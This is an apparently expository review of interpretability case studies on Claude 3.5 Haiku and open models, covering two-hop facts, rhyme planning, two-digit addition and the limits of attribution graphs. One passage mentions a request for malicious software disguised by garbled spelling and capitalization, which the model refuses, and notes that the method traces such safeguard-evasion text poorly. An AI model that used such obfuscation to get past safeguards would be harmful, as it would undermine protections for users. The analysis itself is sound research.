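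In the version Birardi and Paulo released in June 2026, the Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B had 1,182 features. Their method placed 458 of them in eight groups, with a completeness score of 0.83. A human annotation of the same graph used 21 features in five groups and scored 0.70. The researchers then tried to make the model answer Austin instead of the correct capital for each of the other 49 states. They succeeded for 40 states with their own groups, for 38 with the human groups for Texas, and for none with random features.

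Birardi and Paulo acknowledge that, because they developed the method on state capitals, they might have "overfit" their decisions to that template. They therefore tried every ordered pair of states and then applied the method, unchanged, to three other subjects:

| Question | Pairs tried | Successful swaps | With random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
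| Author of the book in which a character appears | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's creator | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The percentages are based on a lenient criterion. For each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of groups, searched for a strength that worked, and counted the pair as a success if any attempt succeeded. But the random features got a similar number of attempts, so the gap between the last two columns is still good evidence that the groups capture something real.

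Even within the original template, success was uneven. Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska hardly ever worked as targets. The researchers think this is probably because the model often fails to name their capitals in the first place. Dallas was also a fortunate choice in this respect, although Gemma gave "Austin" a probability of only 30%.

The rate drops from 72.8% for capitals to 18.9% for painters, which more Dallas graphs could not have shown. All four subjects are two-step facts with short answers, so the rates might be lower still for longer or less orderly reasoning. Birardi and Paulo also don't know whether the failures come from their grouping method, the attribution graphs or the transcoder, because nobody has labelled graphs for the other subjects by hand.

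## The rhyming couplet: "grab it" and "rabbit"

The answer to the Dallas prompt is a single word, so that case study can't show whether a model prepares a word long before writing it. To find out, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet. They supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

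A model could arrive at that ending by improvising, composing the line word by word and choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or by planning, picking "rabbit" before the line begins and writing towards it. The researchers say they expected improvisation, so here, unlike in the cosine study, they found something they weren't looking for.

### A plan on the line break

The line break after "grab it" is a token with its own active features, and the graph for "rabbit" includes some of them. Features active on "it" feed features for words with that sound. These feed features for "rabbit" and "habit", which are active on the line break, before the model has written any of the second line. Edges lead from the line break to features that promote the word "rabbit" at the end of that line.

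To test this, the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They applied this change to one token at a time and recorded the probability of a different final word. The change affected that probability only when applied at the line break.

The planned word also influenced the words before it. In a second graph, computed for the word "like", the same "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. Both lines begin with "His hunger was", so in this example the plan makes a visible difference only from the fourth word on.

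The researchers also had the model rewrite the whole line, with 500 samples for each intervention. That is enough to estimate the probability of each ending quite precisely for this couplet, but it doesn't show whether the results hold for other poems.

### Half of the poems and 70% of the injections

Two further figures make this the best quantified of the well-known case studies. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In a separate test on a random sample of 25 poems, they injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases.

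The first figure is how often the researchers found a plan that the model had made by itself, and the second is how often the model followed a plan that they had imposed on it. Neither figure can substitute for the other. For example, a model that never plans its rhymes in advance might still follow a strong signal imposed at the line break.

Lindsey and colleagues offer two explanations for the poems in which they found no planned word. The transcoder may lack features for the words the model had planned, or the model may not always plan. Suppose the model plans in a share *q* of poems, and the transcoder has a recognisable feature for a share *c* of the planned words. The researchers would then find a plan in

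*q* × *c* ≈ 0.5

of the poems. If the transcoder covers every planned word, the model plans in half of the poems. If it covers only half of them, the model plans every time. The figure fits both cases and everything in between. The injection test can't narrow the range, because the researchers injected two words for which they already had features.

If the researchers injected each of two words into each of 25 poems, the 70% figure means that 35 of 50 injections succeeded, but the paper doesn't confirm this. The 95% Wilson interval would then run from about 56% to 81%, assuming the injections were independent. But each poem would have received two injections, and if both always succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only 25 independent results and the interval would widen to about 50% to 84%. The paper also doesn't say which collection the researchers drew the sample from.

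It also isn't entirely clear what counted as a success. The paper presents examples from four poems as success cases, with one line for each injected word. In the "rabbit" column, the continuation of "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall," is "Soft and slow like a timid hare." "Hare" is close in meaning to "rabbit", but it is not the injected word. Either the researchers counted by meaning, a looser standard than the one they state, or they included the line by mistake. One such case among 50 would change the rate by only two percentage points, but readers can't tell how many there were.

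None of the eight printed lines rhymes with the first line of its poem, so the injected word overrode the expected rhyme. Three of the four lines in the "rabbit" column contain a comparison with "like a", as the original couplet does. This supports the claim that the "rabbit" features influence sentence structure, though the researchers chose which successes to print.

### Two conditions for planning

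In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen set a stricter test for claims of this kind. Ameisen also co-wrote the original Anthropic papers, so the study isn't fully independent of them. It requires a model's internal representation of a future word to do two things:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word at a later position.
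- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it.

Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the difference with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from answering "Austin". But the word "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so the model has not planned backwards.

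The researchers tested five openly available Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. They began with sentences in which the choice of a small word depends on the next one, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next words should be "an accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the sentences that needed it, and its graphs contained features for words such as "accountant" before it produced the article. Switching off these features made "an" less likely, and amplifying them in sentences that a model had got wrong often corrected the article. The same interventions had almost no effect where the right answer was "a", which models tend to choose anyway.

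For couplets, a larger Qwen model wrote 985 first lines on 43 topics, to avoid famous lines that the models might have memorised. Graphs were then computed for up to 100 successful rhymes per model. In the larger models, what these graphs show is mostly closer to improvisation than to the "rabbit" case. The model begins the second line with little planning. Near the end, features that detect the approaching line ending cause the model to retrieve the sound it needs from the first line.

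Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and amplified those for a different one. The largest models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which satisfies the first condition. The effect is fairly large, since the 14-billion-parameter model found a perfect rhyme only about 60% of the time without any intervention.

For the second, they removed the last word from both the original line and the altered one and had the model supply a new ending, with the intervention still in place. If the altered line had set up the new rhyme, that rhyme should have been more likely after it than after the original line, but it was about equally likely after both. The automatic rule for finding rhyme features missed some of them, so the intervention may have been weaker than it could have been. Even so, the result gives little support for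 backward planning.

In a small minority of couplets, however, features for a specific word became active slightly early. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". This suggests that the larger models sometimes plan a short phrase. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* reports the same findings in very similar words, so it is probably another version of the same study and shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

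By these standards, the "rabbit" couplet involves both forward and backward planning. The 70% figure supports only forward planning, because it measures how lines ended, not whether the earlier words prepared for the ending.

### Testing many rhymes without a transcoder

Missing features are a problem only for methods that depend on a transcoder. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) describe the original evidence as "a small number of persuasive examples" and propose a simpler test. They wrote 1,050 first lines with the help of another Claude model, 105 for each of ten rhyme families. To turn a rhyme with "pain" into a rhyme with "sick", they calculated the average difference between the model's internal states on lines from the two families, then added this difference at a single token.

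They tried this on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Adding the difference at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, and most of them produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the right one. Adding it at the line break had a strong effect only in Google's Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

The position matters because even a model that improvises needs the sound of the first rhyme. Changing the model's internal state at the word "pain" may only change which sound it looks up near the end of the second line. The line break has no sound of its own, so rhyme information there is a better sign that the model has prepared for the rhyme. Claude's features at the line break also represented the particular words "rabbit" and "habit", not just a sound.

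Maar and colleagues looked for backward planning by removing the last word of each couplet's second line and showing the model the rest of that line without the first line. All the models completed the line with a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance would predict. They conclude that planning is universal and present even in models with 1 billion parameters.

This result may be compatible with Hanna and Ameisen's, although the two seem to conflict. A line can point towards a rhyme because of its last two or three words. For example, "The sun and" makes "rain" a likely next word, regardless of how the line began. When Maar and colleagues examined Gemma2 9B more closely, they found two attention heads (parts of an attention layer) that carry rhyme information to the second line. These heads usually made a difference only towards the end of that line. Their test can therefore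 detect preparation for a final phrase even if the model had no plan when it began the line.

### Information at the line break that goes unused

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked separately whether a model's state at the line break contains information about the coming rhyme and whether the model uses that information. To answer the first question, they trained simple classifiers to predict the rhyming word from that state. The classifiers worked better on larger models, and in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they did much better at the line break than at the first word of the new line.

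For the second, they replaced the model's state at one token with its state from a poem that called for a different rhyme. They used five pairs of prompts and sampled 20 lines for each. The table shows how often the new line used the other poem's rhyme when they replaced the state in every layer at once.

| Model | Replaced at the last word of the first line | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
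| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models they tested, only Gemma-3-27B clearly used the line break. Replacing its state in the single best layer changed the rhyme in 63% of lines (95% interval: 48% to 78%), and rates for individual prompt pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The test used only five prompt pairs, but Maar and colleagues found the same thing in the same model with different lines and a different method. Size alone can't explain the result, because the Llama model is more than twice as large.

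The "about half" figure for Claude counts the poems in which Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features. Ma and Rui show that information can be present at the line break without influencing the rhyme, so the figure could include poems in which the features had no effect on it. The interventions on the "rabbit" couplet show that the features did influence the rhyme there, but Lindsey and colleagues don't report how many of the other poems they tested in the same way.

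*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found no sign that Gemma-2-2B, a small model, planned its rhyme when given the original prompt. The model continues the carrot line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit," which rhymes as well as Claude's line. Unlike in Claude, suppressing the "habit" features did not change the words leading up to the rhyme. The study's working hypothesis is that the model improvised.

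### A replication and its correction

In the most direct attempt to repeat the line-break experiment, intervening at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, had first reported in April that he replicated the experiment in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. As in Claude, the intervention worked at a single position. In July he corrected the claim, explaining that this position was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word.

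Jacopin (2026) followed this up in *Planning or Improvisation?* with four models and six openly available transcoders. He found that even random features often had their largest effect at the last token, because nothing comes between that token and the next word. An effect at a single position is therefore evidence of planning only if that position is well before the word it affects. The original experiment meets this condition because the line break comes several words before "rabbit".

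In those experiments the prompt stopped just before the rhyme, so the models had nothing left to plan. Jacopin therefore also stopped the prompt at the line break, intervened there and let the models write the entire last line, collecting 8,640 lines. With the smaller of the two transcoders he used for Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples. A typical line began with the injected word and still ended with the poem's own rhyme: "Around the beach he soon found out." In Claude's eight printed lines, by contrast, the injected idea comes at the end, so the intervention there did more than affect the next word.

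Jacopin searched for features by the words they promote, rather than through attribution graphs as Lindsey and colleagues did, so he could have missed features that represent a plan. He therefore also replaced Gemma's entire state at the line break with the state from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result agrees with Ma and Rui's results for small models and doesn't depend on any transcoder.

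His experiments also show how much a result can depend on the choice of feature. In one small Qwen model, injecting one feature raised the target word's probability 3.5-fold, while injecting another raised it 33,860-fold, although the final probability was still below 1%. He notes that Lindsey and colleagues give no numerical strength for their intervention. Readers also don't know whether they tried other features before "green".

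### How far the couplet represents other poems

Anthropic presented the couplet to general readers under the heading "Does Claude plan its rhymes?" The published evidence supports the answer "at least sometimes" for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The couplet is one example of planning, and the injections show that its central mechanism, in which a word represented at the line break determines the end of the line, can operate in many other poems. How often this happens without an injection is uncertain, for the same reasons that the "about half" figure is hard to interpret.

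The couplet finding is a poor guide to language models in general. Most of the open models that can rhyme depend on information at the end of the first line, but only a few are known to use the line break. Evidence that an early plan shapes the whole second line is weaker still. These results don't count against the finding in Claude, which may well work differently. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the original experiment, because neither the model nor its transcoder is publicly available.

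Anthropic could report which of the 25 poems it has already sampled contained planned-word features before any injection, and whether suppressing those features changed the line. Readers would then know how often the model both makes a plan and uses it. They could also see whether injections worked equally well in the poems without such features. If so, the model could evidently use a plan in those poems, but it would remain unclear whether it had made one that the transcoder missed.

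## Two-digit addition: 36+59

Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99 and presented an attribution graph for one, 36+59. Readers can therefore compare the chosen prompt with the whole class it came from, which they can't do for the Dallas prompt or the couplet. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic calls the tasks it studied "representative of ten crucial model behaviors", a description that is easiest to check for addition.

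### Two routes to 95

The full prompt is "calc: 36+59=". The 18-layer model does much better with the prefix "calc:". Haiku doesn't need the prefix, but the researchers kept it so that they could compare the two models.

In Haiku's graph, some features respond to the approximate size of each number and others to its last digit. The features for size activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. Meanwhile, the features for last digits activate a "lookup" feature, which responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. This in turn activates a feature for sums that end in 5. (The full diagram also has a route of moderate precision between these two.)

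Each route makes the answers compatible with it more likely, and 95 is compatible with both. A rough estimate is enough because numbers with the same last digit are ten apart. If the estimate is off by less than five, the correct sum is the nearest number with the right last digit. With an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5, the nearest candidates are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer.

The lookup feature may seem like an unnecessary step, but Ameisen and colleagues show that the model needs something like it. A feature becomes active when its input passes a threshold, and that input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. If *f*(*a*, *b*) is the input for *a* + *b*, then

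*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4).

If both terms on the left pass the threshold, at least one on the right must pass it too. A feature that was active for 1+4 and 2+3 would therefore be active for 1+3 or 2+4, which don't equal 5. So no feature can detect a particular sum directly from the two numbers, and the model has to detect specific combinations first. This argument applies to every sum, so it doesn't depend on the choice of 36+59.

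When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for that longer prompt showed the same kinds of addition features as before and no sign of the school method.

### A neat result and a misfit

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of each group of features in turn. Inhibiting the features for the last digit of either number suppressed the whole last-digit route but left the size route mostly intact. Inhibiting the features for approximate size did the opposite. These results are good evidence that the two routes are at least partly separate in the original model.

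Suppressing the "ends in 6" feature made the model confidently answer 98. The tens digit is unchanged, and 8 is the last digit of 9+9, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6+6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

Ameisen and colleagues report both answers and warn readers not to take such "numerology" too seriously. The broader prediction holds in both cases, since the answer stays in the nineties while its last digit changes. Only the idea that the model doubles the remaining digit fails, and there was no strong reason to expect it, because the researchers had pushed the features below zero rather than replacing one digit with another. If they had published only the 98, many readers would probably have taken it as striking confirmation of that idea.

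### Checking one sum against 10,000

For each feature, the researchers drew a grid with the first number along one side and the second along the other, and shaded each square by the feature's activity at the equals sign. A feature for sums near 92 produces a diagonal band, while one for last digits produces a regular pattern of dots or stripes. For this class of prompts, the grid fully describes when the feature is active.

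The grids show that the features in the 36+59 graph have consistent roles across the class. The lookup feature for 6 and 9, for example, also activates for other pairs of numbers ending in those digits. If the researchers had picked this sum because its features looked tidy on that one prompt, the grids would have shown that the roles didn't hold for other sums.

The paper also examines the connections between features that are the same for every prompt. Across the whole model, many of these connections are misleading because they link features that are never active together. Restricting the analysis to features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums removed many of the misleading connections, and most of those that remained made sense. For example, features for saying a number that ends in 5 receive input from lookup features for 7 and 8 as well as for 6 and 9. This is much better evidence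 of a general mechanism than a few more graphs would be, although the analysis leaves out effects that pass through attention.

A grid shows when a feature is active, but not how much it contributes to each answer. The detailed diagram and interventions are for 36+59, and Ameisen and colleagues don't report how many other sums have equally clear graphs. They mention that some less important features with roughly periodic grids were harder to interpret, but not what share of the features these make up. A complete set of grids therefore doesn't show how often the method succeeds, even within addition.

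For addition, the paper shows Haiku instead of the 18-layer model "because the patterns are clearer". It links to the smaller model's graph and compares the two models' features side by side, which shows that the smaller model has similar families of features with less precise responses.

Haiku answered every sum correctly, so its graphs can't show whether the two routes explain errors. The smaller model was right 98.6% of the time, which implies about 140 wrong answers. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that its less precise features may be responsible, but they don't analyse the errors. It would be easy to check whether the errors fit the two-route account. An answer should be wrong by a multiple of ten if only the estimate of size fails, and close to the right one but with the wrong last digit if only the last-digit route fails.

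The complete check is also limited to problems written as "calc: *a*+*b*=". Lindsey and colleagues found the lookup feature for 6 and 9 active in astronomical tables, a table of costs and academic citations. One citation gives volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volumes are numbered from 1959, so the year should be 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This is a good demonstration that the model reuses the feature outside written sums. But nobody can list all the texts that require hidden addition, so for these the reader again depends on examples the researchers noticed and chose.

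### Labels that looked right in ordinary text

With the full set of sums, the researchers also found mistakes in their feature labels. Working only from passages of text, they had labelled a lookup feature for 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5, because of what came next in those passages.

The lookup feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is easy to mislabel as a feature for sums ending in 5, because the next number will tend to end in 5 when the feature is active, whichever label is right. The labels differ on cases such as 7+8, where a feature for sums ending in 5 should be active and the lookup feature should not. Of the 10,000 sums, 1,000 end in 5, but only 200 combine a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9. The grids for the two features therefore look very different, whereas a sample of passages in which the feature is active may not distinguish the labels.

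The researchers also struggled to distinguish features for approximate size at different scales. They couldn't always tell whether a feature responded to only a few inputs or just seemed to because those inputs were common in their texts.

In most other case studies, nobody can draw such a grid, because no list exists of every passage in which a feature labelled "Texas" or "preeclampsia" should be active. Ameisen and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for less orderly subjects, such as refusal, whose features have many gradations. Similar mistakes are therefore likely in the other case studies, but we can't estimate their rate from addition, because the researchers say only that they made "numerous" mistakes there.

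Committing to labels before an intervention doesn't catch wrong ones, and the intervention may even appear to confirm them. Whether the feature in the 36+59 graph stands for "6 plus 9" or "the sum ends in 5", suppressing it should disturb the last digit of the answer. The wrong label leads to a mistake only when someone applies it to another prompt, such as 37+58. That sum is also 95, but the numbers being added end in 7 and 8, so the prompt should use a different lookup feature.

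A graph can therefore pass its tests on the showcase prompt and still mislead readers about what the same features do on other prompts. The error may have limited consequences here, because the mislabelled feature did belong to the last-digit route, one step earlier than the researchers had thought. The mistake would not invalidate evidence that the route exists, but it might invalidate a claim about how the route works on other prompts.

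### Rules of thumb or a clock?

Other researchers had already found parallel processes in model arithmetic, using different tools. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four open models and concluded that they use a "bag of heuristics", meaning many simple rules that each favour certain answers. One neuron, for example, promotes results between 150 and 180 in subtraction problems. No single rule determines the answer, but together the rules usually make the correct answer the most likely.

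Their study includes the kind of count that the addition graphs lack. For each of the four basic operations, they took the 3,200 most important neurons in Llama3-8B and compared each with a list of rules they wrote after inspecting neurons by hand. An automatic test matched 91% of the neurons to at least one rule, and the researchers report that the rest had no clearly identifiable pattern. A match required an overlap of at least 60%, so some of the 91% may follow their rules only loosely. Knocking out all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%.

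Nikankin and colleagues located the relevant parts of each model using only problems that it had solved, so the selection favours parts that produce correct answers. They also compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On the failed problems, the neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. More rules applied to these problems on average, so a shortage of rules didn't cause the errors. The difference in support begins to explain the errors, but such a small average difference can't explain why the model fails on one sum and not another.

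Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave a more unified account. They found that models represent a number *a* partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles, using the quantities

*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Together these form a shape like a helix. The circle for *T* = 10 works like a clock with ten hours. Starting at 6 and moving forward 9 places leads to 5, the last digit of 36+59. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models add two numbers by combining their positions in this way, and call this the "Clock" algorithm.

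To test the helix representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a model's internal state for one number with a version rebuilt from the helix's components. For addition in GPT-J, an older open model, the rebuilt state restored 7.21 units of support for the correct answer, compared with 8.34 for the original state. A polynomial with the same number of terms restored only 3.09. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses, but they could not isolate the step that turns the positions of two numbers into the position of their sum.

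They ran all 10,000 sums on three models, then used only correctly answered prompts for the replacement tests. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%, and the third model got 77.2%. Their main analysis concerns GPT-J because its neurons are easier to interpret. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for the sum had less influence on the answer. As with Anthropic's choice of Haiku, the model that was easiest to explain received the most attention, even though Llama3.1-8B was more accurate.

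All of these accounts describe addition as a set of parallel processes, including some for the last digit and some for approximate size. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method and recognise many of Nikankin's rules among them. But they also found features that don't fit on circles, such as those for numbers that begin with 95.

Kantamneni and Tegmark say the parts amount to an algorithm, but Nikankin and colleagues disagree. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of model can't be the only reason they differ. Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons into rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted curves to internal states, so they may have described the same computation in different terms. Kantamneni and Tegmark also allow that the Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses. The evidence for parallel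 routes is strong because it comes from several tools, but the boxes in the 36+59 diagram are one way of dividing up the computation, and other ways may also work.

A later study, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), reports separate circuits for separate digit positions and supports this with interventions. This fits the last-digit route, but a circuit for the tens digit is different from a rough estimate of the whole sum. Which method a model uses may depend on how it divides numbers into tokens. Models that read 36 as two tokens, one for each digit, must do extra work to combine them.

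*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports periodic patterns in the number representations of every language model it examined. But only certain combinations of training data, architecture, tokeniser and optimiser produced representations in which numbers fell into groups that a linear classifier could separate. Finding the same periodic pattern in two models is therefore weak evidence that they add in the same way.

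*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) found that models' accuracy collapsed on sums with more digits, even when the models represented last digits better. According to the paper, this is consistent with the bag of heuristics, since rules that work for short numbers need not extend to longer ones. For the same reason, the 10,000 grids can't show how Haiku adds three-digit numbers. Software could check the million sums needed to extend the range to 999, but someone would still have to interpret the features.

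## The failures that were published

*Circuit Tracing* has a long section on limitations, where Ameisen and colleagues present prompts that their method could not explain, hoping to motivate further research. They link to the graphs for some of these prompts, so readers can examine those failures in the same detail as the successes.

It matters whether a reader could have noticed each failure from the graph alone. An obvious failure wastes an hour or two of a researcher's time, but one that looks like a success may end up in a published diagram.

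### When attention does the work

The simplest failure involves the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". In the graph, direct edges run from features for the earlier "Sally" to the output and to features that promote the same word. The graph therefore shows that the model copied the earlier "Sally", but not how it selected that word.

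Researchers had already worked out the missing step in much smaller models. An induction head is an attention head that attends to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Here the current word is "Aunt", and "Sally" followed it last time. An attribution graph doesn't explain why the head attends there, because the method freezes attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might count as a step backwards, since older methods could explain this case.

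A reader could spot this failure, because an edge from a word to its own repetition clearly doesn't explain why the model moved the information there. The completeness score would not reveal the problem, because frozen attention patterns don't lower it. A graph can account for nearly all of a node's input and still lack that explanation.

The second example is a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options (A), (B) and (C). Haiku answers "B". The main path in its graph runs from a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" to the output. Nothing on this path explains how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

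After further investigation, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seemed to be active on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. They suspected that the model attends to the option with an active "correct answer" feature and copies its letter, but they say this account involves "significant conjecture".

This failure is harder to spot than the first because the reader has to know what a full explanation should contain. A reader who knows some history will notice that the path from "(b)" to "B" would make just as much sense if the war had ended in 1776. If the subject were unfamiliar, a short path to the right letter might look like a complete explanation.

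Ameisen and colleagues report "many cases" in which their graphs are "essentially useless" because they lack information about attention. They suspect that attention is the key part of the computation for a wide variety of prompts.

### Text that the transcoder can't reproduce

In another example, a user disguises a request for malicious software by garbling its spelling and capitalization, and Haiku refuses. The graph contains features related to refusal where the model's reply begins, but almost all the nodes on the garbled words are error nodes, so a reader can't trace the refusal back to anything in the request.

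The failure on garbled text comes from poor reconstruction. Even on average, the largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues did not find the result surprising, because garbled text is unlike most of what the transcoder was trained on. But it limits the method's use for studying attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which often involve deliberately strange text.

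Failures that show up as error nodes are the easiest to recognise, because the nodes are visible in the graph and software can count them before anyone reads it. Ameisen and colleagues say that their numerical scores have been useful for flagging prompts the method handles badly, and this is the kind of failure those scores can detect.

### Features that are too specific

The twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" failed in a different way, because no single "say 'during'" feature was active on all of them. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, in which a transcoder learns several narrow features instead of the one general feature a person would expect. Each narrow feature might still mean something, such as one kind of context that calls for the word.

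In a related problem, feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on specific cases that have their own features. For example, the transcoder might learn separate features for New York and Los Angeles, along with a feature for all *other* US cities. Someone who labelled the last one "US cities" would wrongly expect it to activate on New York and Los Angeles.

A reader could spot this kind of failure only by comparing the features across prompts. The graph for any one of the twelve prompts might contain a box labelled "say 'during'" with an edge to the correct word, and nothing in that graph would look wrong.

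The "during" problem is also hard to fix, because features became more specific as the transcoder grew. A smaller transcoder would have more general features but would capture less of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues blame error nodes partly on transcoders too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents. A larger transcoder might therefore help with the garbled request but make the "during" problem worse.

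### Missing steps that leave no trace

Attribution graphs leave out inactive features by default, so they can miss cases in which one feature suppresses another, as in the study of unfamiliar names. If the model invents a sport for someone it has never heard of, a full explanation has to include why the "can't answer" features were inactive. The graph would show only how the model arrived at the sport, and a reader might not realise that anything was missing.

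Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect that it matters. To find candidates, researchers compared prompts about known and unknown people, such as Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin, and looked at features active in at least one prompt of each pair. This works when someone can think of the right comparison. Ameisen and colleagues point out that it also gives up some of the method's main advantage, exploring a graph without a hypothesis. They suggest searching instead for inactive features that switching off one other feature would activate, but the transcoder has tens of millions of features to search.

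The paper's comparison of two kinds of transcoder shows another step that can disappear from a graph. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer has a path through seven features, all related to Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaces them with features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, and Ameisen and colleagues present this mostly as an advantage. But the layer-by-layer graph also shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph doesn't. If these features also reinforce each other in the original model, the simpler graph describes the wrong mechanism. A reader couldn't tell this from the simpler graph alone, and might even consider that graph one of the method's clearer successes.

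### Failures chosen to illustrate causes

These examples show how the method can fail, but not how often it fails in each way. Ameisen and colleagues chose them to illustrate particular limitations, so the Aunt Sally prompt and the multiple-choice question can't be used to estimate what share of failures attention causes.

The selection probably favours failures that are easy to explain, too. To illustrate a cause of failure, researchers need a prompt for which they can identify that cause, and preferably one where nothing else went wrong. They can explain the Aunt Sally failure because they already know how induction heads work. A graph that made no sense for reasons nobody could identify would be a poor illustration, though it might be more typical of the prompts that the researchers gave up on. The unclear medical case in the companion paper is closer to this kind of failure, since it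 appears without an explanation of what went wrong.

The examples are also short. None involves a long document or a long chain of reasoning, although the companion paper lists both among the situations where the method gives no insight. So no published graph shows what those failures look like.

If researchers drew a random sample of 40 failed prompts and assigned causes to each, they could report, for example, that attention contributed to 22 failures, that error nodes contributed to 15, and that 9 remained unexplained. The numbers could add up to more than 40 because a graph can fail for several reasons at once. Developers could use these counts to decide which problem to work on first, which they can't do if they know only that a problem occurred in "many cases."

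The chosen failures are still valuable because they are specific enough for other researchers to try to fix. Anthropic's own team later tried to fix two of them.

### Returning to Aunt Sally

The attention study by Kamath and colleagues uses the same Aunt Sally and World War II prompts. It explains attention patterns by breaking them down into interactions between features.

For each pair of positions in the text, an attention head computes a score that helps determine how much one draws on the other. If *x* is the model's internal state at the position that is drawing information and *y* is its state at the other position, the score is *x*ᵀ*Wy*, where *W* is a matrix that belongs to the head. Each state is approximately a sum of features, with *x* ≈ Σ*aᵢvᵢ* and *y* ≈ Σ*bⱼvⱼ*. Here *a* and *b* are the activities of the features, and each *v* is the direction that represents a feature inside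 the model. The score then splits into one term for each pair of features:

*x*ᵀ*Wy* ≈ Σ *aᵢbⱼ*(*vᵢ*ᵀ*Wvⱼ*).

The full version also has terms for a constant and for what the features don't capture. The largest terms show which pairs of features made the head attend where it did. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph, so readers know which heads to examine.

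Haiku's largest transcoder has an average of 235 active features at each position, so one head would have more than 55,000 feature pairs for a single pair of positions. The method is useful only if a few kinds of feature pair dominate.

In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that carry "Sally" to the end of the text appear to combine two rules of thumb, one for attending to any name and another for attending to the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads had already marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle by connecting first names to the titles before them. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the calculation in the relevant heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts instead.

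This explains something the original graph left out, but the explanation is incomplete because Kamath and colleagues set aside the effect of word order, which would matter if the text mentioned two aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, and they suspect this was because other heads compensate when some stop attending. They call even a more detailed picture of a similar prompt, about an Aunt Mary Sue, a "dramatic oversimplification".

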